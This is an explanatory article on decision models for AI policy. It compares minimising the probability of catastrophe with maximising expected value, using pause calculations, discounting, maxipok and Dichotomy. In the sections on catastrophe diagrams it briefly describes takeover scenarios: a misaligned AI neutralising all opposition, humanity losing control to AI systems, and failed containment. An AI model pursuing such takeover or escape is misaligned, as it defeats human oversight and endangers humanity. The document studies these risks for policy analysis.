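# Minimising the probability of catastrophe or maximising expected value in AI policy models

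## The two objectives and a pause decision worked through both

An AI policy model is a simplified description, usually in numbers, of a choice about the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The modeller considers several courses a government or company could take, assigns probabilities to the good and bad outcomes of each, and ranks the courses. Economists and philosophers have built such models mainly to study whether to pause AI development, whether to accelerate it, and how much to spend on making it safe. The outcome they most want to avoid is a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They weigh this risk against the benefits of advanced AI, such as cures for disease and much longer lives, and in some models the value of a civilisation that lasts for millions of years.

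Modellers can rank policies by two main objectives. Under the *catastrophe-probability objective*, the best policy is the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe, regardless of its other effects. Under the *expected-value objective*, the modeller assigns a value to every outcome, multiplies each value by the outcome's probability, and prefers the policy with the highest total. The choice of objective matters for policies that make catastrophe less likely but have other drawbacks. A pause is the clearest example because it improves safety by delaying AI development.

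### The diagram and its value node

Decision analysts draw such problems as influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the choices, the uncertain events and the quantity the decision maker wants to optimise. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and describe the diagram as a replacement for awkward manipulations of decision trees. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recounts that readers had to track down their original article, a 1981 technical report, until the journal *Decision Analysis* published it in 2005.

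Herrala, Ekholm and Oliveira (2023), in *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation*, formally define influence diagrams. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for value nodes. Arrows between them show influence and may not form a loop. The probabilities at a circle depend on the states of the nodes whose arrows point into it. A value node has a function that maps the states of the nodes pointing into it to a single number.

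The pause decision can be modelled with three nodes. The square is the choice between continuing development and deploying advanced AI now, or pausing for five years and deploying it then. The circle is the uncertain event, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and an arrow runs from the square to the circle because the choice changes the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that probability is 10 percent without the pause and 8 percent with it (these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them). The diamond is the value node, and an arrow runs to it from the circle because the value of the outcome depends on whether a catastrophe occurs.

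The two objectives differ in whether the diagram has an additional arrow directly from the decision (the square) to the value node (the diamond). *Flexible Policy Construction by Information Refinement* (2013) uses the textbook example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. The person's satisfaction depends on both the weather and the decision, because an umbrella is a burden on a dry day. If the pause diagram has a similar arrow, the value can also depend on whether the pause delayed the benefits of AI. Without the arrow, the value node holds only two numbers, one for survival and one for catastrophe. As long as the number for survival is higher, the policy with the highest expected value is the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe. Minimising the probability of catastrophe is therefore a special case of maximising expected value, in which the modeller assumes that a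 policy's only important effect is on the probability of catastrophe.

Influence diagrams do not require either objective. Herrala and colleagues note that maximising expected utility is the default, but an analyst can substitute another objective, such as conditional value-at-risk, which scores an option by the average of its worst outcomes.

### The P × K rule

Let P be the probability that no catastrophe occurs, and let K be the *value given survival*, the expected value of the future on condition that no catastrophe occurs. Give catastrophe the value zero. The catastrophe branch then adds nothing to the sum, and the expected value of a policy is

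P × K.

The research group Forethought uses the same product in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), calling the factors Surviving and Flourishing and giving the best feasible future a value of 1. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of survival this century at about 80 percent and expects the future, if we survive, to be about 10 percent as good as it could be. On those rough numbers, raising K from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

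Option a beats option b when P_a × K_a is greater than P_b × K_b. Dividing both sides by P_b and by K_a, which is legitimate while both are positive, gives the rule

P_a / P_b > K_b / K_a.

The left side is the factor by which option a improves the chance of survival, and the right side is the factor by which it worsens the future that survivors get. If K is the same for every option, the right side equals 1, the rule reduces to P_a > P_b, and the two objectives agree. They also agree if the safer option has the higher K, so they can disagree only if the safer option lowers the value given survival.

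In the example, the pause raises P from 0.90 to 0.92. It therefore has higher expected value than continuing as long as it lowers K by less than 1 − 0.90/0.92, or about 2.2 percent. This limit is the same for any measure of value that sets catastrophe at zero.

The 2.2 percent depends on the ratio of the two survival probabilities, so the same two-point cut is worth far more when the initial risk is high. A pause that brought the risk down from 90 to 88 percent would raise P from 0.10 to 0.12 and be worth up to 16.7 percent of K. A report that a policy "cuts the risk by two points" omits the initial risk, which the comparison also needs.

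Setting catastrophe at zero is harmless if every catastrophe has the same value, because an expected-value ranking does not change when the modeller moves the zero point or stretches the scale. Suppose that catastrophe has the value c. The expected value becomes P × K + (1 − P) × c, which equals c + P × (K − c), and the constant c in front drops out of every comparison. The rule keeps its form, with each K now measured upwards from catastrophe:

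P_a / P_b > (K_b − c) / (K_a − c).

The loss of value that a pause can justify depends on the value assigned to catastrophe. If catastrophe means a world as bad as survival is good, so that c = −K, the five-year pause is worthwhile at a loss of up to 4.3 percent of K instead of 2.2 percent. If catastrophe means a takeover by AI systems whose future is half as valuable as ours, the limit falls to 1.1 percent. If survival had a lower expected value than catastrophe, reducing the probability of catastrophe would do harm, even if K were the same for every option.

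The shortcut fails when one policy leads to worse catastrophes than another, because c no longer drops out. Forethought partly addresses this by widening the category of catastrophe. It counts a future as lost if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100 percent is a future at the 99.99th percentile of what one expects. The P × K shortcut then holds approximately, though a takeover that leaves a future of substantial value counts as survival.

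### The people alive now

The decision now depends on whether a five-year delay would lose more or less than 2.2 percent of K, and that depends on whose lives K includes. On the *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who already exist count, while the *impersonal view* also counts people who might come to exist. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the risk of individual death stands out from the person-affecting perspective, while risks to humanity's survival become a central concern from the impersonal one.

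The first calculation uses the person-affecting view and measures value in years of life. In Bostrom's round figures, people alive today have on average 40 years left without advanced AI, and would have about 1,400 if AI-driven medicine held their mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Calculating their loss from a delay requires the notion of a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the yearly hazard of death is constant at m, a fraction e^(−mt) of a group is still alive after t years, and the average remaining life is 1/m years. Forty remaining years thus correspond to a mortality of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. This is a *background hazard*, a risk that people face for as long as the world lacks advanced AI.

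If development continues, everyone faces the 10 percent risk at once and the survivors get the long life:

0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 years per person.

With the pause, a fraction e^(−5/40), or 88.2 percent, of the people now alive reach the deployment date. Averaged over everyone, the five years of waiting contribute 4.7 years of life. Those who reach deployment then face the 8 percent risk:

4.7 + 0.882 × 0.92 × 1,400 ≈ 1,141 years per person.

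Continuing wins by about 119 years. Roughly one person in eight dies while waiting and misses the extension altogether, a loss several times the 2.2 percent that the added safety could justify. A formula in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the two effects. The "existential impact" of an action is the change in P multiplied by the old K, here 0.02 × 1,400, a gain of 28 years. Its "trajectory impact" is the new P multiplied by the change in K, here a loss of 147 years. (The two miss the exact total by 0.4 of a year, because people who die in a catastrophe at the end of the pause have still lived through the wait, so that catastrophe is worth slightly more than zero.)

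On these assumptions, no improvement in safety could justify the five-year pause. Even if it removed the risk from AI entirely, people now alive would average 1,240 years, compared with 1,260 without a pause. With the same cut in risk from 10 to 8 percent, a pause would raise the average only if it lasted less than about eleven months. A five-year pause could also raise the average if the risk were much higher. If the pause cut the risk from 90 to 88 percent, waiting would give 153 years per person and continuing would give 140.

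The result depends heavily on the constant mortality of 1/40, which is too high for the next five years. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of a world population slightly above eight billion. The average person can have 40 years left while few people die in any one year, because most deaths among people now alive lie decades ahead. At the present death rate, roughly 3.8 percent of people now alive would die during the pause instead of 11.8 percent, and the pause would yield about 1,244 years per person. Continuing is still better, but by 16 years instead of 119. A pause that brought the risk below about 6.8 percent would be better than continuing, so it is no longer true that no amount of safety could justify a five-year wait.

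### A billion years

On the impersonal view, we can assume that humanity lasts a billion equally good years if it avoids catastrophe. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.90 × 1 billion, or 900 million years. Even on the assumption least favourable to the pause, that the five years of waiting are worth nothing, pausing has an expected value of 0.92 × (1 billion − 5), or just under 920 million years. The pause loses five billionths of K, and it could lose up to about 2.2 percent before its expected value fell to that of continuing.

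The future need not be anything like that long to justify the pause on this count. Five years are 2.2 percent of 230 years, so any civilisation that would last longer than 230 years is enough. The pause lost in the person-affecting calculation, even though the lifespans there are longer than 230 years, because people who die waiting lose their entire extension and the rest lose little, whereas a civilisation as a whole loses five years.

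Calculations like this one motivate both *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions, and maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In the example, the expected-value objective gives the same answer as the catastrophe-probability objective when the future is long, because K hardly differs between the options.

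The calculation assumes that nothing except AI threatens humanity during the pause, and that the pause lowers the risk without anyone learning anything from it. Herrala and colleagues distinguish decisions that change the probability of an event, such as servicing a car engine, from decisions that change what one knows about it, such as inspecting the engine. The example treats the pause as only the first kind. If the five years also revealed whether the system was dangerous, and the developers could still call off deployment, the pause would be worth more than the two-point reduction in risk alone.

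### Discounting

A long future carries this weight only if later years count as much as earlier ones. *Discounting* gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives, and the *discount rate* r sets how fast the weight falls: a benefit t years away keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of it. Suppose that only value after deployment counts. The pause then moves the whole valuable future back by five years and multiplies K by e^(−5r). By the P × K rule, the pause wins if

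0.92 / 0.90 > e^(5r),

that is, if r is below ln(1.0222)/5, or about 0.44 percent a year. Above that rate continuing wins, however long the future lasts. At half a percent a year, a billion years weigh no more than 200 undiscounted ones.

The threshold falls inside the range that economists recommend. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed experts on the social discount rate, the rate at which governments should discount the future benefits of public projects. The median answer was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of respondents found that figure acceptable. The working-paper version reports over 200 respondents, a mean of 2.27 percent and a range from 0 to 10 percent. Either the median or the mean would reverse the verdict on the pause by a wide margin.

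Applying them directly would be a mistake, though, because a social discount rate applies to money, and part of it reflects the expectation that future people will be richer and so benefit less from an extra dollar. K measures value, so the component that fits it is the pure rate of time preference, the weight that a benefit loses merely by coming later. The survey passage in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) reports that the most common answer for this component was zero, the median 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. An analyst who adopts zero would pause, while the median is just above the threshold, which favours continuing. The respondents had public projects in mind, not the end of humanity, so their answers are limited evidence about AI, but they do show that a rate just above the threshold is not an eccentric choice.

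The threshold also depends on assuming that the years before deployment are worth nothing. If a year before deployment is worth half as much as a year after it, the threshold rises to 0.98 percent. If both are worth the same, the pause remains the better choice at any discount rate, because it postpones the danger without giving up any value.

### The verdicts side by side

The table collects the results. The discounted rows count only value after deployment.

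| What the value node counts | Continue | Pause five years | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival alone | 90% | 92% | Pause |
| Life-years per person now alive, mortality 1/40 a year | 1,260 | 1,141 | Continue |
| Life-years per person now alive, present death rate during the pause | 1,260 | 1,244 | Continue |
| A billion-year future, no discounting | 900 million years | 920 million years | Pause |
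| A billion-year future, discounted at 0.5% a year | 180.0 weighted years | 179.5 weighted years | Continue |
| A billion-year future, discounted at 2% a year | 45.0 weighted years | 41.6 weighted years | Continue |

The probabilities of catastrophe are the same in every row. Two people can agree on the forecast of AI risk and on how a pause would change it, and still disagree about whether to pause.

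Bringing deployment forward by five years while raising the risk from 8 to 10 percent is the same choice in reverse, so every verdict in the table holds with "accelerate" in place of "continue". Spending on safety is different because it need not delay deployment. Suppose that a society could cut the risk from 10 to 8 percent by giving up a tenth of its consumption for five years, and that the value of a year is proportional to consumption. Each person would lose the equivalent of half a year of life. That is 0.04 percent of a 1,400-year lifespan and 1.25 percent of a 40-year one, both within the 2.2 percent limit, so the spending is worthwhile on the person-affecting view even if AI never extends anyone's life.

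## AI risk diagrams that end in a catastrophe node

Several published diagrams of AI risk end in a catastrophe node and have no value node, so they can be used to estimate only the probability of catastrophe under each policy. Anyone who ranks policies using only such a diagram is adopting the objective of minimising that probability, whether or not the people who drew it meant to recommend that.

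### What the end nodes contain

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), written at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, contains one of the most explicit examples. It models the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Most of the model is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The outcome at the top, "ASI catastrophe", occurs only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence is possible, someone builds the "seed" AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, containment fails, human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. Decision nodes for possible interventions feed into the tree, as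 in an influence diagram, but no value node follows the catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined. They call its meaning a thorny moral issue and say that the answer does not affect their modelling. Their one assumption about it is that the existence of an AI able to dominate the world is not in itself a catastrophe. If loss of control did count as a catastrophe, the last three of the six conditions would drop out of the tree, and research on safe goals could no longer lower the probability of catastrophe.

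Benefits appear only in the text around the diagram. Barrett and Baum remark that a good outcome could matter as much as a catastrophe, partly because a safe superintelligence could help with other global risks. They assign no probabilities, so they leave comparing interventions to future work. According to GCRI's summary of the paper, researchers who had those probabilities could estimate each intervention's effectiveness, meaning how much it reduces risk. In a companion chapter (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, Barrett and Baum discuss the trade-off more directly. They list weighing risks against potential benefits among the challenges and warn that regulation could be costly and impede harmless research, but the chapter's fault tree still ends in ASI catastrophe.

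*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about catastrophic AI risk. The model runs from analogies and general beliefs about AI, through possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and the effects of safety research, to failure modes. A post from the project, *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, calls the failure modes the model's "principal outputs" and describes them as points of no return, after which existential catastrophe is very likely. In one group of failures, a misaligned AI or coalition gains enough power to neutralise all opposition. In the other, humanity gradually or suddenly loses control to many AI systems, none of which dominates.

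Humans survive in some of these failures. The post includes futures in which people are stuck in a "sufficiently suboptimal state", and others in which competition destroys most of what people value. Deciding which futures are bad enough to count as failures requires a scale of value, so the project's end nodes already contain a value judgment. This part of the diagram treats economic growth, a benefit in many other models, as a risk factor because faster growth after advanced AI arrives makes it more likely that one AI project dominates and that society comes to depend on AI.

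The project's model was meant to inform decisions, and the post proposes to do this by tracing how upstream changes affect the failure modes. Another post, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, notes that everyone making decisions in this area already relies on implicit probabilities and goals. A model whose final output is the likelihood of failure can make the probabilities explicit, but it leaves the goals implicit.

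Recent work uses the same kind of ending. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a fictitious scenario from a superintelligent AI, through bioweapons and drones, to human extinction. It places the main safeguard early in that pathway, where developers should halt when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios and estimates how likely each is and how likely doom would be if it happened. Multiplying these two probabilities for each scenario and adding the products gives the total probability of doom.

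Other researchers favour Bayesian networks, which are influence diagrams with only chance nodes, for estimating risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends them for overlapping risk pathways, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them for cyberattack scenarios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes them for setting risk thresholds and calls their use in AI risk management underexplored. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Bayesian networks make causal structure explicit and let analysts revise a risk estimate as evidence arrives, though large networks are hard to quantify and compute. Bayesian networks help analysts estimate a risk, but even with a perfect estimate, analysts would still have to decide what to give up to reduce it.

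### Reasons to stop at catastrophe

Ending a diagram at a catastrophe node lets people with different values share a model. Someone who cares only about people now alive and someone who cares about the next billion years can both accept that a policy carries a 10 percent risk, and they can argue about the evidence for that figure without settling their moral differences. This is a good reason for a project like MTAIR, which aims to find out where experts disagree, to end its diagrams there. However, it doesn't justify ranking policies by their risk of catastrophe alone.

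The modeller also avoids putting a price on extinction. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), reports that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, depending partly on the definition. The results of a model that used one of these estimates would depend mostly on which one the modeller chose. Governments often convert lives into money with a "value of statistical life", which is derived from small risks to individuals. Barrett doubts that this is appropriate for a global catastrophe.

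Neither reason implies that only catastrophe matters. Baum and Barrett themselves start from an ethics of maximising expected value in a paper on assessing all global catastrophic risks together, and they give an equation for the expected value of an action.

### Why "never build" scores best

If AI is the only source of catastrophe in a diagram, no option can score better than never building advanced AI. In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires that someone builds the seed AI, so if nobody ever does, the probability of catastrophe is zero regardless of the other five conditions. The MTAIR failure modes also presuppose high-level machine intelligence. Another option can tie with never building only by making an AI catastrophe impossible. This ranking does not depend on any probability estimates, so better forecasting cannot change it.

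Barrett and Baum's 2017 chapter names "relinquishment", or abstaining from developing artificial superintelligence, as an important class of options. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without these risks, while preserving access to current, safe AI. Their proposal considers benefits that a catastrophe node omits. If the only objective is to minimise the probability of catastrophe, there is no reason ever to lift the halt, since lifting it cannot lower the risk.

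Whether a ban minimises the probability of catastrophe depends on how well it is enforced. Barrett and Baum doubt that all countries would agree to regulation and enforce it, and risky research could continue wherever they did not. Suppose that a ban leaves a 30 percent chance of a secret project, which would have a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The ban then carries a 6 percent risk, higher than the 5 percent risk of a supervised project. If better inspections cut the chance of a secret project to 10 percent, the risk under the ban falls to 2 percent. The ban is then the better option by this measure, even if safe AI would have cured every disease.

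The same problem affects less drastic policies. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds advanced AI and a 10 percent chance that it is catastrophic if built, for a total risk of 8 percent. Halving either number lowers the total to 4 percent, so the two changes have the same effect on the catastrophe node. But halving the chance that AI is built leaves a 36 percent chance of getting safe AI, while halving the chance that it is catastrophic if built leaves a 76 percent chance.

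"No catastrophe" covers both a world with safe AI and a world without advanced AI. Barrett and Baum mention that a modeller could adapt their tree to good outcomes by replacing unsafe actions with safe ones. But maximising the probability of the safe AI node would give "never build" a score of zero, making it the worst option, and would treat a world without advanced AI as no better than a catastrophe. To rank the options sensibly, a modeller needs separate values for safe AI, no advanced AI and catastrophe. If catastrophe is valued at zero, the P × K rule favours taking a 10 percent risk of it over never building when the future with safe AI is more than about 11 percent better than the future without advanced AI.

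### Repairs that leave out the value node

Modellers can try to avoid the "never build" result without valuing outcomes. They can restrict the list of options, rank options by cost per percentage point of risk removed, or minimise risk within a budget. The table applies these methods to four options, of which a government can choose one. All the figures are invented. The benefits forgone are what people lose because AI arrives late or never, and a catastrophe diagram does not include them.

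| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Spending | Spending per point removed | Benefits forgone | Full cost per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | $0 | – | $0 | – |
| Build with a safety programme | 7% | $60 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Pause five years, then build | 6% | $20 billion | $5 billion | $500 billion | $130 billion |
| Never build | 0% | $40 billion | $4 billion | $20,000 billion | $2,004 billion |

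If the modeller removes "never build" from the list of policies, the five-year pause has the lowest risk. But a ten-year pause with a 5 percent risk would be safer, and a fifty-year pause with a 2 percent risk would be safer still. If longer pauses are safer, minimising risk means choosing the longest pause on the list, so the modeller who drew up the list has in effect chosen the policy.

That choice implies a price on catastrophe, even though the modeller shortened the list to avoid naming one. Never building removes six more percentage points of risk than the pause and costs $19,520 billion more, counting the benefits forgone, or about $3,250 billion a point. Someone who accepts these figures and still prefers the pause must value the removal of a point at less than that. They must also value it at more than $460 billion, because the pause costs that much more than the safety programme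 and removes one more point. Multiplied by 100, these limits value preventing a certain catastrophe at between $46 trillion and $325 trillion.

Barrett ranks options by how much they reduce catastrophe risk per unit of cost, and GCRI describes the most cost-effective options for ASI in the same way. The method works well when two projects do the same job. In Baum's example, research finds a way to get a 1 percent risk reduction for $20 million instead of $25 million, so the research is worth $5 million. This calculation doesn't require a value for the catastrophe, because the risk reduction is the same in both cases.

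If cost means spending alone, however, "never build" comes first in the table, at $4 billion a point. An inspectorate may be cheap compared with a large research programme, even though the technology it forbids is worth trillions. Counting the forgone benefits reverses the order, putting the safety programme first, the pause second and "never build" last. But the modeller must then put a dollar value on what AI would do for people, which is a large part of what a value node would have required. Barrett's own worked example concerns asteroids, comets and nuclear war, with asteroid deflection and food stockpiles as the remedies. Spending is a fair measure of cost there because asteroids, unlike AI, are a source of danger but not of benefits.

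Even with complete costs, choosing by the ratio can lead to the wrong option. If a government values each point of risk removed at $1,000 billion, the safety programme yields a net gain of $2,940 billion and the pause yields $3,480 billion, so the pause is better despite costing more than six times as much per point. The ratio is also undefined for building now, which costs nothing and removes no risk. Barrett suggests buying the most cost-effective measures first and continuing until a budget or a risk target is reached, but someone still has to set the budget or the target.

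Suppose the government minimises risk within a fixed budget. With $50 billion, it can afford "never build" and chooses it. With $30 billion, it can afford only the pause or building now, and it chooses the pause, but only because inspectors happen to cost more than $30 billion. If the budget also covers forgone benefits, the government chooses the safety programme with a limit of $100 billion, the pause with $1 trillion and "never build" with $25 trillion. The choice then depends on how much benefit the government allows people to lose.

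A budget is also a crude way to express that judgment, because losses below the limit have no effect on the choice, while any loss above it rules an option out. With a limit of $1 trillion, the government would pay the extra $460 billion for the pause even if the pause were only a thousandth of a point safer than the safety programme. It would also reject an option that removed all the risk for $1,001 billion.

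## Whether the chance of survival can stand in for the value of the long-run future

The best-known argument for ranking policies by their probability of catastrophe, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts by estimating how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the stars within its reach. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could sustain ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If future people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

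Bostrom concludes that lowering *existential risk*, the probability of catastrophe, matters more than speeding up technological progress, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. People can realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, whereas galaxies last billions of years, so never settling the stars is far worse than settling them late. He holds that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

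### Where the 10 million years come from

Bostrom does not show his calculation, but the P × K rule reproduces it. Suppose that a civilisation which avoids catastrophe flourishes for T years, each as valuable as the next, and that a delay of d years removes d of them. Without the delay, the expected value is P × T. If the delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by Δ, the expected value becomes (P + Δ) × (T − d). The two are equal when

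d = Δ × T / (P + Δ).

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, Δ × T is 10 million years. The break-even delay is that figure divided by a probability, which can't exceed 1, so the delay is at least 10 million years. It is about 11 million years if the chance of survival rises from 90 to 91 percent, and almost 20 million if it rises from 50 to 51 percent. The two-point gain from the pause in the running example would justify waiting about 22 million years.

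With an exchange rate like that, even a tiny effect on the probability of settling the stars outweighs any realistic effect on the date. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, that they can replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!" He thinks the same reasoning applies to other views that add up value across people and do not count later value for less. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from never expanding at all, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.)

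The length of delay that a higher chance of survival can justify depends heavily on discounting. Bostrom notes that the loss from delay would remain enormous even with some discounting, but the figure of 10 million years would no longer hold. If only the years after settlement count and the discount rate is 0.01 percent a year, raising the chance of survival from 90 to 91 percent would justify a delay of about 110 years, compared with 11 million without discounting.

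The calculation also assumes that the civilisation that expands is equally valuable however long it waits. This is hard to believe for a delay of 10 million years, since culture and biology would both change. The assumption is safer for a delay of a few years, though even a short delay can change what follows.

### People who already exist

On the person-affecting view, however, Bostrom concludes in the same paper that preventing extinction is very important but does not take priority over everything else. This assumes that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Each person would then lose about 40 years of remaining life to extinction, and he puts that loss, for the six billion people of 2003, in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease.

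Bostrom then considers the chance that some people now alive will see ageing cured and live to enjoy the resources of other stars. He thinks it unwise to put this chance below about 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. Whether so small a chance matters depends on whether extra resources keep improving a life. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than people of modest means, but that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which need not lose value so quickly. If extra years lost no value at all, a 1 percent chance of a billion years of experience would be worth 250,000 times as much as 40 ordinary years.

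A catastrophe would destroy that chance, and so would dying of old age before the technology arrives. Where speed and safety conflict, Bostrom thinks that a utilitarian who counts all possible people should always choose safety. One who counts only existing people has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 model of when to deploy superintelligence quantifies this trade-off.

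### Maxipok and the two effects of a policy

Bostrom later condensed his advice for impersonal altruists into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". Someone who follows maxipok compares policies by P alone, so the rule can mislead them only if the safer policy lowers K. *Astronomical Waste* gives a good reason to think that a short delay barely lowers K. But a policy can also lower K by leaving humanity with worse institutions for a billion years, and the argument about delay does not address that.

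MacAskill complains that people easily confuse "existential risk" with the risk of extinction, and that the term obscures the difference between two ways of affecting the future. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Guive Assadi divide a policy's effect into existential and trajectory impact. They note that humans could survive an existential catastrophe, for example under a totalitarian regime that never ends, or as a species that a misaligned superintelligence conserves as people conserve giant pandas.

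They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which one simply wastes the time or money at one's disposal. The gain in expected value is P_x K_x − P_b K_b. Adding and subtracting P_x K_b turns this into the existential impact plus the trajectory impact:

(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

Maxipok takes account of only the existential impact.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent at all future times. With K_b set to 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, so the world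 is better off without the government, yet someone who follows maxipok would form it.

The government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent, because it would then save more expected value than it gave up.

Counting the 5 percent loss as an existential catastrophe would not solve maxipok's problem. Every future under the world government would then be a catastrophe, so the probability of an acceptable outcome would be zero and maxipok would correctly reject the government. But maxipok would also reject it if the alternative were a 90 percent risk of extinction, even though accepting it would then preserve 95 percent of the future's value instead of an expected 10 percent. A rule that sorts futures into two classes cannot give the right answer in both cases, whatever threshold it uses.

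### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be a good guide if surviving futures hardly differed in value. Bostrom suggested this in a reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a condition they call *Dichotomy*. It requires that possible futures cluster around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can move the outcome outside the two clusters.

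Dichotomy supports maxipok only if people can noticeably change the probability of the lower cluster and differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. How small they must be depends on the policy. A modeller can safely ignore differences among good futures if they stay below the 2.2 percent limit for the five-year pause, or below 1 percent for a policy that removes a 1 percent risk.

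Bostrom mentions the idea that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would approach the optimum over time. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Such a world would not be guaranteed to end up near the optimum, and it could settle at many different levels of value.

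A subtler version of the argument relies on wealth. People soon have enough for themselves, so if future people are immensely rich and care even slightly about doing good, they might spend nearly all their wealth on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. People who spend on moral causes may also be wrong about morality and, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

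Dichotomy could also hold if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. This has some intuitive appeal. Few people would give up a restored Earth where a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives for a 0.1 percent chance of something better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. Such a world therefore seems to have a good part of all possible value already. But the limit has to lie in a narrow range. If it is too high, many futures fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the present world is already near it and the long-run future offers little more.

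The larger difficulty is that badness does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one solar system full of happy people nearly reaches the upper limit, while suffering adds up across all the others, then even a tiny probability of the worst futures makes the expected value of survival negative. Preventing extinction would then do harm in expectation, so an upper limit on value cannot justify maxipok unless badness is limited too.

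MacAskill and Assadi take most seriously the idea that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. If so, any future that missed that use would be nearly worthless by comparison. Some reports of human experience fit this idea. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

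Other evidence counts against the idea that the best possible experiences are vastly better than the best human ones. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may follow a similar law. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 percent chance of ten neutral years. All this is little evidence about beings whose minds could differ greatly from ours, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

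They argue that Dichotomy would fail even if the best uses of resources were that much better, because different groups may divide space between them. If a group that uses resources in the best way controls 30 percent of all resources, the future has about 30 percent of its possible value, and raising that share to 31 percent improves the future without preventing any catastrophe. One reader of the paper objects that dividing space among vast numbers of groups would have the opposite effect. The differences between territories would average out, so most futures would have a similar total value, and reaching the point of division would matter most. The objection is right about chance differences between territories. But a policy that changed the average, for example by giving better values more influence before settlement began, would still change the total, though this might be hard to do.

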